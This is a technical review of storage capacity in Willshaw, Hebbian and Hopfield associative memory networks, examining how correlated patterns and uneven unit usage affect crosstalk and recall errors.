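# Do capacity limits derived for random patterns hold for correlated, learned features?

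## The random-pattern model and what it predicts about unit reuse

An associative memory is a network that stores patterns of activity in the connections between its units and recalls a whole pattern when it receives part of it. One unit can belong to many patterns, so the network can hold far more of them than a scheme that reserves separate units for each. But every added pattern changes connections that other patterns also use, and past a certain number of patterns, recall breaks down. Since the late 1960s, theorists have calculated this limit for several kinds of network, and their formulas also imply how many patterns each unit belongs to when the network is full.

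Nearly all of these formulas hold for patterns drawn independently at random. Experiences, words and images resemble one another in ways that random draws do not. The same may be true of the features in a trained neural network, which often represents more features than it has units. Knoblauch (2024), in *Neural auto-association with optimal Bayesian learning*, concluded that theories of storage capacity depend strongly on independence assumptions that real applications seldom meet. How far the classical results apply to correlated patterns and learned features therefore depends on exactly where they rely on randomness.

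### Patterns, usage and recall

The model has n units, each either active or silent. A pattern is a specification of which units are active. If k units are active, the pattern's activity level is f = k/n, and a code is sparse when f is small. The memory holds M patterns. Its storage capacity is the largest M at which recall still meets a stated error criterion, and the choice of criterion can change the capacity severalfold. The load is M divided by the number of connections per unit, or about M/n in a fully connected network.

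The usage of unit i, written u_i, is the number of patterns in which it is active, and "unit reuse" means usage above one. The unit's popularity is u_i divided by M. The overlap of two patterns is the number of active units they share.

Theorists generate random patterns in two ways. *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory* (Sacramento and Wichert, 2012) compares them. The first method picks exactly k of the n units for each pattern. The second makes each unit active independently with probability f, so the number of active units varies around k. Most of the literature treats the two as nearly interchangeable, though proofs tend to need the second.

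Recall starts from a cue, typically some of the active units of a stored pattern with all other units silent, and the network fills in the missing units. Yao, Gripon and Rabbat (2013), in *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks*, distinguish this task, auto-association, from hetero-association, where the cue and the answer are different patterns. In both tasks, a unit receives some input because of the pattern being recalled and some because of the other stored patterns. The input due to other patterns is called crosstalk, and it determines the network's capacity.

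### The Willshaw network

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described the simplest network of this kind in *Nature* in 1969. Each connection is either on or off, and all are off at first. To store a pattern, the network switches on the connection between every pair of units that are active in it. A connection that is already on stays on, so the final state does not depend on the order of the patterns or on how often two units were active together.

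To recall a pattern, one activates the units in the cue. A unit then becomes active if the number of active units with switched-on connections to it reaches a threshold, which equals the number of units in the cue. If the cue contains only units from the stored pattern, every unit in that pattern reaches the threshold, because storing the pattern switched on its connections from all the cue units. The only possible error is then that a unit outside the pattern also becomes active, which happens when storing other patterns has switched on its connections from every cue unit.

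The capacity follows in a few lines, and Sacouto and Wichert (2023), in *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory*, state the assumptions as they go. Take two units. The chance that both are active in a given random pattern is f × f = f², so the chance that this pattern leaves their connection off is 1 − f². The connection is still off after M patterns with probability (1 − f²)^M. The expected fraction of switched-on connections, p, is therefore

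p = 1 − (1 − f²)^M ≈ 1 − exp(−M f²),

where the approximation holds for small f². Turned round, it gives the number of patterns that fills the connections to a chosen degree: M ≈ −ln(1 − p)/f².

Now present a whole stored pattern as the cue. A silent unit becomes falsely active if all k of its connections to the cue are on, which happens with probability p^k. There are n − k silent units, so recall produces (n − k)p^k false activations on average. Sacouto and Wichert take one such unit as the tolerable limit. With half the connections on, p = 1/2, that criterion gives 2^k ≈ n, or k ≈ log₂ n, and the capacity is

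M = ln 2 / f² ≈ 0.69 / f².

The reason for stopping at half is that a switch carries the most information when it is on as often as off. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) recovers the classic optimum of ln 2, about 0.69 bits per connection, in the limit of a very large network. By the paper's formula, the network keeps at least half of that maximum for any p between about 0.1 and 0.9, provided the activity level adjusts to match. In the same paper, the figure of 0.69 applies when any one given pattern must be perfectly stable. If all M patterns must be stable at once, and each has the same number of active units, the capacity drops by a factor of three, to 0.23 bits per connection.

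### Where the derivation uses independence

Raising 1 − f² to the power M assumes that the patterns are drawn independently of one another. Families of similar patterns violate this assumption.

One of the two assumptions behind the term f² is that every unit has the same chance of being active. Sacouto and Wichert stress that having few active units per pattern does not guarantee this. If all inputs activate the same few units, most of the network goes unused. They plotted how often each pixel is on in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and found that the frequencies were not low and varied from pixel to pixel.

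The other assumption in f² is that units within a pattern are active independently of one another. This is false when every pattern has exactly k active units, because if one unit is active, only k − 1 of the others can be. The chance that two given units are both active is then k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), slightly below f². Knoblauch traced an anomaly to this small departure from independence. A learning rule that is optimal in theory performed worse than a cruder approximation when the patterns had a fixed number of active units and the network recalled them in several rounds, keeping only the most probable units each time. The anomaly did not occur with patterns that met the independence assumption.

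Finally, p^k treats the k connections between a silent unit and the cue as independent. They are not quite independent, because they all end at the same unit, and a unit with high usage has more of its connections on. How much this matters depends on sparseness. *Neural Associative Memory and the Willshaw--Palm Probability Distribution* (2008) notes that earlier proofs covered only extremely sparse patterns, with k of the order of log n, and that results for larger k had been doubted for that reason. Sacramento and Wichert rely on that analysis and accept the approximation whenever k grows more slowly than n. Dubreuil and colleagues are more cautious and neglect correlations only when f is much smaller than 1/√n.

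### An example with 1,024 units

Let n = 1,024 and k = 10, so k = log₂ n and f ≈ 0.0098. Then f² ≈ 0.0000954, and half the connections are on after M = 0.693/0.0000954 ≈ 7,268 patterns, a load of about seven patterns per unit. A silent unit passes the threshold with probability 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024. There are 1,014 silent units, so recall from a complete cue activates about one wrong unit on average.

Each pattern includes a given unit with probability f, so the unit's usage follows a binomial distribution with mean Mf ≈ 71 patterns and standard deviation √(Mf(1 − f)) ≈ 8.4. All but two or three of the 1,024 units should have a usage between about 46 and 96. Two patterns share k²/n ≈ 0.1 units on average. About 91% of pairs share none, 9% share one, and fewer than 0.4% share two or more.

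The estimate of one false unit is accurate to within a factor of about two. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015) derives a correction for connections that end at the same unit, which adds 0.3 of a unit to the expected error with these numbers. Fixing the number of active units at exactly ten lowers the fraction of switched-on connections from 50% to 46%, which roughly halves the false activations before the correction is added. Together, the two effects leave about 0.6 false units per recall. Adjustments of this size are unsurprising because the activity level is 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.03, which is not far inside the range where Dubreuil and colleagues would ignore correlations.

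The network can store fewer patterns if it must recall them from partial cues. If a cue gives only five of a pattern's ten units, a silent unit needs just five switched-on connections to be activated by mistake, and a network with half its connections switched on then activates about 32 wrong units. To keep the error to one unit with such a cue, the network can store only about 3,000 patterns instead of 7,268. A capacity figure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quality of the cue.

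A network of 1,024 units can hold more than 7,268 patterns if each pattern has fewer active units, though each pattern then carries less information. Sacouto and Wichert put the best k at log₂ n − 2, which is 8 here. With k = 8 and the criterion of one false unit, the formulas above give about 8,950 patterns and 0.55 bits per connection, compared with 0.54 bits for k = 10. Both values are well below the limit of 0.69 bits, which a network approaches only at very large n.

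Experiments have reached loads above one. The survey *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017) reports a Willshaw network of 4,096 units that stored up to 7,000 patterns and retrieved them from noisy versions. It describes the patterns as moderately sparse, with f near 1/√n. If that means k is about 64, the formulas would give a capacity of about 8,600 patterns with perfect cues. The experimental figure is therefore plausible, even though it is doubtful that connections are independent at this activity level.

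### What is prediction and what is counting

Mean usage is the same for any code with the same number of patterns, units and active units per pattern. M patterns with k active units each contain Mk active entries, so the mean usage across n units is Mk/n. If all 7,268 patterns took their ten units from the same 100, those 100 would have an average usage of about 727 and the other 924 would have none, but the mean across all units would still be 71. A measured mean usage of Mk/n in a brain or a trained network is therefore no evidence that its code is random.

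The mean number of patterns per unit is a substantive prediction only if the model also predicts M, the number of patterns stored. According to the Willshaw capacity formula, a network with activity level f can hold about ln 2/f² patterns before false activations exceed the criterion. At that capacity, the mean is ln 2/f. This prediction can fail if the patterns are correlated, because the same n and k may then support a quite different M.

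The model's prediction about the spread of usage can also fail. For random patterns, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the mean, or 12% of the mean here, and the relative spread shrinks as networks grow. With a million units and k = 20, mean usage at capacity is about 34,700 and the standard deviation is about 186, or half a percent of the mean. If some units serve ten times as many patterns as others, the spread is therefore far outside what random choice produces.

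Overlaps are the remaining test, but their average adds less than one might think. A unit with usage u_i is shared by u_i(u_i − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, so the usages fix the mean overlap completely:

mean overlap = Σ u_i(u_i − 1) / (M(M − 1)) ≈ k²/n + (n/M²)(σ² − Mf),

where σ² is the variance of usage across units. For random patterns σ² is almost equal to Mf, the last term vanishes, and k²/n remains. In the example, a standard deviation ten times larger would raise the mean overlap from 0.10 to 0.23. An elevated mean overlap is thus the same finding as an elevated spread of usage, in different units.

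The distribution of overlaps can reveal structure that the mean overlap misses. If patterns fall into tight groups but every unit is used equally often, the mean overlap stays near chance while a minority of pairs share most of their units. Under the random model, about 25 of the 26 million pairs in the example would share four of their ten units, and most likely none would share five. A handful of pairs sharing five units would therefore be enough to reject the model, even if usage were perfectly even.

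### Sparse Hebbian networks

A connection in a Willshaw network has the same weight whether two patterns have used it or twenty. Under a Hebbian rule, each pattern instead adds a term to the weight that depends on the joint activity of the two connected units. The covariance rule, the version most common in capacity theory, adds (x_i − f)(x_j − f), where x_i is 1 if unit i is active in the pattern and 0 if it is silent. Subtracting f makes the contributions of unrelated patterns cancel on average, provided that every unit's true activity level is f.

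A rough calculation gives the capacity. When the cue is a complete stored pattern, each of its active units receives a signal of about k from that pattern. Every other pattern contributes a random term with mean zero and variance of about k f², and because the patterns are independent the variances add up to M k f². To become falsely active, a silent unit would need crosstalk of about k, and for a bell-shaped distribution that has a probability near exp(−k²/(2M k f²)) = exp(−n/(2Mf)). False units stay few in comparison with the k correct ones if this probability is below about f. Solving for the load gives

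M/n ≈ 1 / (2 f ln(1/f)).

The load is thus proportional to 1/(f ln(1/f)), the scaling that Dubreuil and colleagues cite for covariance-rule networks in the sparse limit. The factor of one half agrees with the 0.72 bits per connection that Sacramento and Wichert quote for this rule. Dubreuil and colleagues add that Elizabeth Gardner found a similar scaling when she computed the maximum load over all possible connection strengths, so the scaling is not specific to one learning rule. Equivalently, the number of connections a unit needs is proportional to the information in a pattern times the number of patterns. *Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory* (2007) uses this proportionality as its standard for nearly optimal storage.

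For n = 1,024 and k = 10, the Hebbian formula gives a load of 11, or about 11,300 patterns, and a mean usage of 111. A network this small probably would not reach these values, since the formula describes a limit. Gripon and colleagues simulated a Willshaw network and a plain Hebbian network without the subtraction of f. Both had 2,048 units and had to complete patterns of eight active units when half of those units were missing. The Willshaw network did slightly better, so the Hebbian network's graded connections brought no gain.

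### What has been proved

The derivations above are heuristic at several points, but theorems now cover some of the same questions. Gripon and colleagues assumed independent patterns in which each unit is active independently with probability ln n/n, so a pattern has about ln n active units. The units that receive the most signals become active. They set M = α n²/(ln n)² and asked whether the network recalls a stored pattern unchanged when the cue is the pattern itself. As n grows, the probability that it does tends to one if α is below −ln(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.46 and to zero if α is above it. The constant is smaller than 0.69 because the patterns are sparser, with k equal to ln n instead of log₂ n, and the network reaches its limit with 37% of its connections on. If the cue lacks a fraction ρ of the pattern's active units, the critical α is −ln(1 − e^(−1/(1 − ρ))). When the cue is half the pattern,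 this is about 0.15, a third of the full-cue value.

The narrow-usage prediction is a step in the proof, and the argument for the upper limit on M depends on it. With probability approaching one, the usages of all the units in the cue lie within any chosen percentage of Mf. The theorem does not automatically extend even to random patterns with exactly k active units. Gripon and colleagues expect the same result for these patterns but could not prove it, because the patterns lack the independence that the proof needs.

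Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, extended the analysis to networks whose connections join r units at a time instead of two. Under the same assumptions about the patterns, both Willshaw and Hebbian versions can store on the order of n^r/(ln n)^r patterns, and if r grows in proportion to ln n, the capacity rises faster than any power of n. These are lower bounds for the stability of any one given pattern. Löwe and Vermet do not claim that all patterns are stable at once, and they do not cover damaged cues or patterns with a fixed number of active units. Mean usage at these loads is of order (n/ln n)^(r − 1), so moving from pairwise connections to triples squares its order of magnitude without making the patterns less random. The number of patterns per unit in a full network therefore depends on how many units each connection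 joins as well as on how sparse the code is.

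## How correlated patterns raise crosstalk

Patterns can depart from independence in three ways. Some units may belong to more patterns than others, some patterns may share more units than expected by chance, and some units may tend to be active together. Each departure breaks a different step of the Willshaw derivation and affects recall differently. The earlier network of 1,024 units, with 7,268 patterns of ten active units each, can illustrate all three. The figures below for this network are calculated directly from the Willshaw formulas and are not published results.

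### Three departures from independence

Uneven usage is the simplest case. In the patterns {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, unit 1 is used three times and units 2, 3 and 4 are used once each. This violates the assumption that each unit is active with the same probability f.

Some patterns can overlap heavily even when all units are used about equally often. Suppose that the 7,268 patterns come in 3,634 random pairs, and that the two members of a pair share nine of their ten units. The patterns are then no longer independent, as they must be to justify raising 1 − f² to the power M. The members of a pair use many of the same connections, so only 31% of the network's connections are on, compared with 46% for independent patterns with exactly ten active units. Unrelated units therefore almost never become active by mistake. The unit that belongs only to the other member of the pair is much more likely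 to, because nine of its ten connections from the cue are certain to be on and the tenth is on with probability 0.31. Recall activates about 0.3 wrong units on average, fewer than the 0.5 for independent patterns, but nearly all of them belong to the cued pattern's partner. If the cue omits the unit that distinguishes the two patterns, it matches both equally well.

Such overlaps are often deliberate. Sacouto and Wichert want every unit to be active equally often, but they also want similar inputs to have codes that share many active units. A useful code may therefore use its units equally often without its patterns being independent.

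Units can also tend to be active together even when the patterns are independent of one another. Suppose the 1,024 units are divided into 512 fixed pairs, and each pattern consists of five pairs chosen at random. Usage is as even as before and the mean overlap is still 0.1, so neither measure would detect the problem, which is that units within a pattern are no longer active independently. Every pattern contains both members of a pair or neither, so an outside unit's connections to the two members are either both on or both off. A unit outside the pattern is therefore wrongly activated if five pairs of connections happen to be on, rather than ten separate connections. With 43% of these connections on, the probability of this is about 0.43⁵ ≈ 0.014, and recall activates about 14 wrong units instead of 0.5.

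### Why uneven usage raises the mean overlap

The earlier formula for the mean overlap comes from counting pairs of patterns. A unit i that is active in u_i patterns is active in both members of u_i(u_i − 1) ordered pairs of different patterns. Summing this over all units counts each pair once for every active unit its two patterns share. Dividing the sum by M(M − 1), the total number of ordered pairs, gives the mean overlap.

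For the patterns {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, unit 1 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the other units contribute nothing. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives a mean overlap of one, which is correct because every pair shares only unit 1. The formula does not depend on how the patterns arose, so it applies to both neurons recorded in people and simulated units.

If n, k and M are fixed, the mean overlap depends only on the spread of usage. When the standard deviation of usage is c times the mean, the overlap is about 1 + c² times its chance value. In the example, a standard deviation of 71 patterns, equal to the mean, roughly doubles the overlap from 0.098 to 0.194. Sparsity doesn't change, because every pattern still has ten active units.

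### A popular unit in Willshaw recall

A popular unit causes far more errors than the change in mean overlap suggests. Consider units i and j, and suppose that their usages differ but that they are otherwise independent. Unit i is active in u_i patterns, and a fraction u_j/M of those should also contain unit j. The two units are then active together in about u_i u_j/M patterns, and the probability that their connection is on is about

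1 − exp(−u_i u_j/M).

For two units of average usage, the exponent is 71²/7,268 ≈ 0.69, so the probability is one half, as before. If unit i has three times the mean usage, the exponent triples and the probability rises to 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. When the cue is a complete pattern of ten average units, unit i becomes falsely active with probability (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, compared with (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 for an average unit. The table shows what happens if the network recalls each of its 7,268 patterns once.

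| Usage relative to the mean | Patterns containing the unit | Connections on | Probability of false activation | Recalls with the unit wrongly active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 29% | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 71 | 50% | 0.001 | 7 |
| 2 | 142 | 75% | 0.06 | 401 |
| 3 | 213 | 87.5% | 0.26 | 1,856 |
| 5 | 355 | 97% | 0.73 | 5,032 |

A unit with three times the mean usage is active in about 2,070 recalls but should be active in only 213 of them, so about nine in ten of its activations are errors. Less-used units make fewer errors than average, but they cannot offset these errors because an average unit makes only seven.

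Popular units also cause errors when they are part of the cue, because their connections to other units are mostly on and so do little to exclude outsiders. If five of the ten units in a pattern have three times the mean usage, an average outside unit becomes falsely active with probability (7/8)⁵ × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.016. Recalling that pattern then activates about 16 wrong units, even if all the outsiders have average usage.

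The effect on a whole network can be severe. Suppose that 512 units have a usage of 142 and the other 512 have none. The standard deviation of usage then equals the mean, and the mean overlap doubles. About 94% of the connections among the used units are on, and recall activates about 263 wrong units. Because the patterns use only 512 units, the network's capacity falls to about 1,800 patterns, a quarter of the original figure.

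Published analyses support the formula behind these numbers. In *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, Graham and Willshaw calculate that a unit with usage u has a share 1 − (1 − f)^u of its connections switched on, which is 88% for a usage of 213. Gripon and colleagues analysed a related network whose units form blocks, with one active unit per block in each pattern. They showed that connections at the same unit depend on each other only through that unit's usage, so they are independent once the usage is known. This dependence is weak for random patterns and grows when usage is uneven.

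### Simulations with uneven and correlated messages

*Storing non-uniformly distributed messages in networks of neural cliques* (Boguslawski, Gripon and colleagues, 2013) tested such a block network with 2,048 units in eight blocks of 256. Each block stands for one position in a message, and each unit in it for one possible value at that position, so a stored message has eight active units. The cue supplied four of the eight values, and the network filled in the other four over several rounds by choosing the unit with the most input in each block.

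When all values were equally likely, the network stored 15,000 messages and failed to retrieve 2.9% of them. When the values followed a Gaussian distribution, so that some were much more common than others, the error rate was 4.7% with only 2,000 messages. The uneven distribution reduced the capacity more than sevenfold, though the exact factor depends on how concentrated the Gaussian is.

Another test used all units equally often but correlated the units within each message. The values in a message were either all odd or all even, and the network could store 8,000 messages at the original error rate. Odd messages make up half the total but can use only a quarter of the connections between any two blocks, so those connections fill up twice as fast. This accounts for most of the drop in capacity and predicts a limit of about 7,500 messages.

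Boguslawski and colleagues also point out that a set of identical messages produces no errors, even though unit usage is as uneven as possible. Frequently used units cause errors only when they combine with many different units, because their connections then spread across the network.

One remedy they tested adds two random bits to each value, so that a common value alternates among four units and each is used about a quarter as often. This brought the error rate for the Gaussian messages close to the rate for evenly distributed ones. But recovering the lost capacity this way required enlarging the blocks from 256 to 1,024 units, which gave the network 16 times as many possible connections.

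### Thresholds that depend on usage

A network can also keep its uneven usage and allow for it during recall. To see the problem, suppose a noisy cue has ten units, six from the stored pattern and four wrong. A unit of average usage that belongs to the pattern receives six signals from the correct cue units and about two from the wrong ones, or eight in total. A unit outside the pattern with three times the mean usage has 7/8 of its connections on, so it receives 8.75 signals on average. No single threshold can reliably include the first unit and exclude the second.

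According to Graham and Willshaw, Buckingham and Willshaw identified this problem in 1993 and proposed setting a separate threshold for each unit to minimise the number of errors. Buckingham's earlier *Delicate Nets, Faint Recollections* (1991) found in simulations that even a fully connected Willshaw network performed worse than existing analyses predicted, and derived a more accurate analysis. The formulas that Graham and Willshaw take from this work average over the usages a unit might have, instead of assuming that every unit has the same share of switched-on connections.

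Graham and Willshaw replaced the separate thresholds with a simpler procedure. Let d be the number of signals a unit receives through switched-on connections, and let a be the number of active cue units with any connection to it, on or off. The procedure computes

score = 1 − (1 − d/a)^(1/u)

for each unit and activates the units with the highest scores. For an outsider, d/a is typically 1 − (1 − f)^u, so its score is typically f, whatever its usage. In the example, the popular outsider now scores about 0.010 and the average unit that belongs to the pattern scores about 0.022, which restores the correct order.

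They calculated the benefit for a hetero-associative network with 48,000 input units, 6,144 output units and an activity level of about 0.03. They defined capacity as the number of pattern pairs the network could store before recall produced one error. With 40% of each cue wrong and more than a tenth of the possible connections present, using the score gave three to nearly four times the capacity of applying a common threshold to d. Part of that gain came from dividing by a, which corrects for missing connections. Correcting for usage alone multiplied capacity by 2.5 to nearly 3.

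The patterns in that calculation were random, so usage varied only by chance. But the network stored few patterns, and chance variation is large relative to the mean when usage is low. At a load of 741 patterns, one of the capacities in the paper, mean usage is about 22 and the standard deviation is about 21% of the mean. Variation of that size was enough to reduce capacity by more than half when cues were noisy.

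With noise-free cues, the usage correction made no difference. A unit that belongs to the pattern then has d/a = 1 and a score of one. A high-usage unit outside the pattern also scores one if all its connections from the cue are on, so the procedure cannot separate the two. The unit with three times the mean usage in the table would keep its 1,856 false activations. A threshold that minimised this unit's errors would keep it permanently silent, which would also remove its 213 correct activations. Usage-dependent thresholds help with noisy cues but cannot restore information that the on/off connections have lost. A Hebbian network, by contrast, can correct for usage as it stores each pattern.

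### Correlated patterns in dense Hopfield networks

Mathematicians have studied correlated patterns most closely in the Hopfield network, a Hebbian network whose units take the values +1 and −1. In the standard version both values are equally likely, so f = 1/2 and usage is even on average. The weight between units i and j is the sum over patterns of the product of their two values, divided by n. Sarup and Seok (2017), in *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks*, write out what unit i receives when the network is in stored pattern m. The input is the correct value plus the crosstalk

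κ_i = Σ x_i^μ q(μ, m),

where the sum runs over the other patterns μ, x_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ, and q(μ, m) is the average over units of the product of the two patterns' values. The unit takes the wrong value if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the correct value and is larger than one. For independent patterns q is close to zero, of order 1/√n, and the crosstalk has a variance of about M/n.

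In that case, the network can make all its patterns exactly stable if M is below about n/(4 ln n). If a few errors are acceptable, the limit is about 0.138n. Above that load, according to *Learning About Learning* (2026), a single wrong unit can start an avalanche of errors that ruins recall.

Theorists long disagreed about how correlation affects these limits. Some argued that correlated patterns each carry less unique information, so a network with a fixed information capacity could in principle hold more of them. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) also presents this argument. Others argued that if q does not shrink with network size, crosstalk overwhelms the signal and the network cannot store more patterns as it grows.

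Löwe (1998), in *On the Storage Capacity of Hopfield Models with Correlated Patterns*, set out to settle the question with two models. Both use a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each value depends only on the one before it. In the image model, the patterns are independent but neighbouring units within a pattern have the same value with probability s. In the sequence model, the units are independent but each unit keeps its value from one pattern to the next with probability s, as in successive frames of a film. Independent patterns correspond to s = 1/2. Löwe's theorems state that the network can store M = n/(γ log n) patterns, all exactly stable with a probability that tends to one as n grows, under these conditions:

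- image model: γ ≥ 2(s² + (1 − s)²)/(s(1 − s));
- sequence model: γ > 32 s(1 − s)(s² + (1 − s)²).

Both expressions equal 4 at s = 1/2, which recovers the classical result. Both halve if only one given pattern must be stable. These are sufficient conditions, so they give lower bounds on capacity and do not show where storage fails.

In the image model, correlation lowers the bound. At s = 0.9, γ is 18.2, so the guaranteed capacity is 4.6 times smaller than for independent patterns. The value of q between two patterns is still zero on average, but its variance is 4.6 times larger because neighbouring units tend to agree or disagree in groups. For crosstalk, n correlated units are therefore equivalent to n/4.6 independent ones. If small errors are acceptable, Löwe's bound is proportional to n and again falls as the correlation strengthens. Löwe's method did not extend to two-dimensional images.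 *The storage capacity of the Hopfield model and moderate deviations* (Löwe and Vermet, 2005) later related capacity to the probability of unusually large correlations between patterns. Its examples include patterns whose units are correlated as in the Ising model, a physics model in which neighbouring units influence one another.

A direct calculation contradicts the theorem's implication that correlation raises the guaranteed capacity of the sequence model, by a factor of 1.7 at s = 0.9. At that value of s, patterns d steps apart have q ≈ 0.8^d in a large network. Suppose a unit is +1 in the pattern being recalled and −1 in the five patterns before it and the five after it. The recalled pattern contributes +1 to the unit's input, the ten neighbours contribute about −5.4, and the remaining patterns together add at most +2.6. The total is negative, so the unit flips to the wrong value. About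 four units in every thousand have these values, however large the network is, so the pattern cannot be exactly stable. The same argument rules out exact storage of long sequences whenever s is above 2/3.

The proof wrongly multiplies the contributions of different units as if they were independent, although they all depend on the history of the unit receiving the input. The corresponding step in the image model causes a smaller error, because the shared part averages out over many units. Sarup and Seok say that Löwe's work predicts that correlation reduces capacity, and they report that simulations support this. The direct calculation also suggests a loss, whereas the published formula for sequences implies the opposite.

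The information argument may still hold for other learning rules, since it concerns what a network could store in principle. But a plain Hebbian rule does not exploit the redundancy. It adds similar patterns together, so the units that distinguish a pattern from similar ones are the most likely to be wrong.

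## Networks in which some units are used far more than others

Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, showed how a small change to the Hebbian rule corrects for unequal popularity among units, and what drawbacks the correction has. They studied semantic memory, the general knowledge of what words and objects mean. Earlier attempts to store descriptions of concepts in Hebbian networks had worked only for small sets.

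In their model, each of the n units receives connections from C others, so the load is M/C. The popularity of unit i is a_i = u_i/M, and its average over all units is f.

### A bias that grows with the number of patterns

The covariance rule, the standard Hebbian rule for sparse patterns, gives the connection from unit j to unit i the weight

J_ij = (1/(Cf)) Σ (x_i^μ − f)(x_j^μ − f),

where the sum runs over all patterns μ. During recall, a unit has connections from about Cf active units. Dividing by Cf therefore sets a convenient scale: the pattern being recalled contributes about 1 to the input of each unit that belongs to it and about 0 to the input of every other unit. This contribution is the signal. A unit becomes active if its total input exceeds a threshold U between 0 and 1.

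The other patterns contribute the noise, or crosstalk. Each of them adds (x_i^μ − f)(x_j^μ − f)/(Cf) for every active sending unit j. If units i and j are active independently of each other, the average of this term over the patterns is (a_i − f)(a_j − f)/(Cf). Adding up M patterns and Cf senders gives

mean crosstalk ≈ M (a_i − f)(ā − f),

where ā is the average popularity of the units in the recalled pattern. The mean is zero if every unit has popularity f. If popularities differ, ā is usually above f, because popular units by definition turn up in more patterns. When the standard deviation of usage is c times the mean, ā averages f(1 + c²), and the mean crosstalk at unit i becomes about M f² c² (a_i/f − 1).

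This effect can be large. In the earlier network of 1,024 units and 7,268 patterns, M f² is about 0.69. With c = 1 and U = 0.5, a unit with three times the mean popularity receives an average crosstalk of about +1.4. This exceeds the signal of 1, so the unit tends to become active whichever pattern the network is recalling. A unit with a tenth of the mean popularity receives about −0.62. When it should be active, its total input is only 0.38, which is below U, so it stays inactive.

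Adding connections does not solve the problem. For random patterns, the crosstalk at a typical unit has a standard deviation of about √(Mf/C), which stays the same if C grows in proportion to M. But the mean crosstalk does not depend on C and keeps growing with M.

### Subtracting each unit's own popularity

The bias disappears if the rule subtracts the true popularity of the sending unit instead of the network-wide average f. The terms x_j^μ − a_j then add up to zero over the patterns, whatever the popularity of unit j. It no longer matters what the rule subtracts for the receiving unit, since any constant there multiplies a sum of zero. Kropff and Treves subtracted nothing, which leaves

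J_ij = (1/(Cf)) Σ x_i^μ (x_j^μ − a_j).

Multiplied out, this weight is M/(Cf) times the difference between the fraction of patterns in which both units are active and the product a_i a_j. It is therefore proportional to the true covariance of the two units and is the same in both directions. The standard rule computes a covariance only when every unit has popularity f. It also strengthens a connection when both of its units are silent, which Kropff and Treves considered biologically implausible, and the new rule does not.

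To test the rule, they simulated networks of increasing size with C = 0.17n. They defined capacity as the number of stored patterns at which the network still retrieved 70% of them. Some networks stored random patterns, and others stored correlated patterns from a hierarchical procedure, in which random "parent" patterns influenced the stored patterns with varying strength but were not stored themselves.

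With random patterns, capacity rose in proportion to C under both rules. With correlated patterns, it did so only under the corrected rule. Under the standard rule it collapsed, falling towards zero when C was very large. The bias explains why capacity stops growing with C but not why it declines, since the bias alone would produce a plateau. *Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory*, a later paper by Kropff, adds that the number of patterns stored per connection converged to a common value in the three cases where capacity grew with C. For these patterns, the correction therefore recovered the full capacity found with random patterns.

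The correlations in this test were fairly weak, and Kropff and Treves needed a different procedure to produce stronger ones for their next experiment. They also started each recall from the complete pattern and checked whether the network stayed there. Their capacities therefore measure how many patterns are stable, and a network that had to recall patterns from partial cues would hold fewer.

Another limitation is that the rule needs every unit's popularity before it stores the first pattern. Kropff and Treves argued that the rule suits semantic memory, because people meet each concept many times and estimates of popularity can improve gradually. Estimates can't improve this way in a memory for single events. They suggested that the hippocampus, the brain region most closely associated with such memories, avoids the problem by giving similar events dissimilar codes.

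### Why capacity differs from pattern to pattern

Once the rule has removed the bias, the remaining crosstalk at unit i has a variance of about

(M/C) × a_i × S_pattern / f,

where S_pattern is the average of a_j(1 − a_j) over the active units of the recalled pattern. The term a_j(1 − a_j) is the variance of a sending unit's activity across patterns, so units that are nearly always silent or nearly always active add little noise. The factor a_i appears because unit i receives crosstalk only from patterns in which it was itself active.

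The capacity follows from asking when wrongly active units begin to make the noise worse. Let S_network be the average of a_j(1 − a_j) over all n units, and let ε be the fraction of units that are wrongly active. These units contribute noise in proportion to ε × S_network, and the correct ones contribute in proportion to f × S_pattern. Recall breaks down at about the point where the two are equal, so ε ≈ f S_pattern/S_network. For a receiving unit of average popularity, the variance is (M/C) S_pattern, and the chance that crosstalk exceeds the threshold is roughly exp(−U²C/(2M S_pattern)). Setting this equal to ε gives

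M/C ≈ U² / (2 S_pattern ln(S_network/(f S_pattern))).

Apart from a constant inside the logarithm, this matches Kropff and Treves's result that capacity is proportional to 1/[S_pattern ln(S_network/(f S_pattern))]. If all units have popularity f, S_pattern and S_network both equal f(1 − f), which is about f in a sparse code. The expression then reduces to 1/(f ln(1/f)), the scaling for random patterns.

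S_pattern varies between patterns, although S_network does not, so the network no longer has a single capacity. The formula is more useful when rearranged to give the number of connections per unit that a given pattern needs. In the network of 1,024 units, a pattern of ten units with three times the mean popularity needs about 2.3 times as many connections per unit as a pattern of ten average units. If C lies between the two requirements, the network can recall the pattern of average units but not the pattern of popular ones, even though it stored both in the same way.

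Patterns made up of popular units also have a weaker signal. Under the corrected rule, an active sending unit contributes in proportion to 1 − a_j, so the total signal is 1 − ā instead of 1. Recall fails if the signal is below the threshold U, even with almost no crosstalk. With U = 0.6, no pattern with an average popularity above 0.4 is stable. The effect is small in sparse codes. In the comparison just made, the signals are 0.99 and 0.97, so nearly all of the extra requirement comes from noise.

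Kropff and Treves called patterns with a high S_pattern "informative", hence the title of their paper. They meant something like entropy, since a(1 − a) is largest at a = 1/2, when a unit's activity is hardest to predict. The word can mislead, because the activity of a rarely used unit does more to identify a pattern than the activity of a commonly used one. In a sparse code, the "informative" patterns are built from widely shared units, and distinctive units make a pattern more robust.

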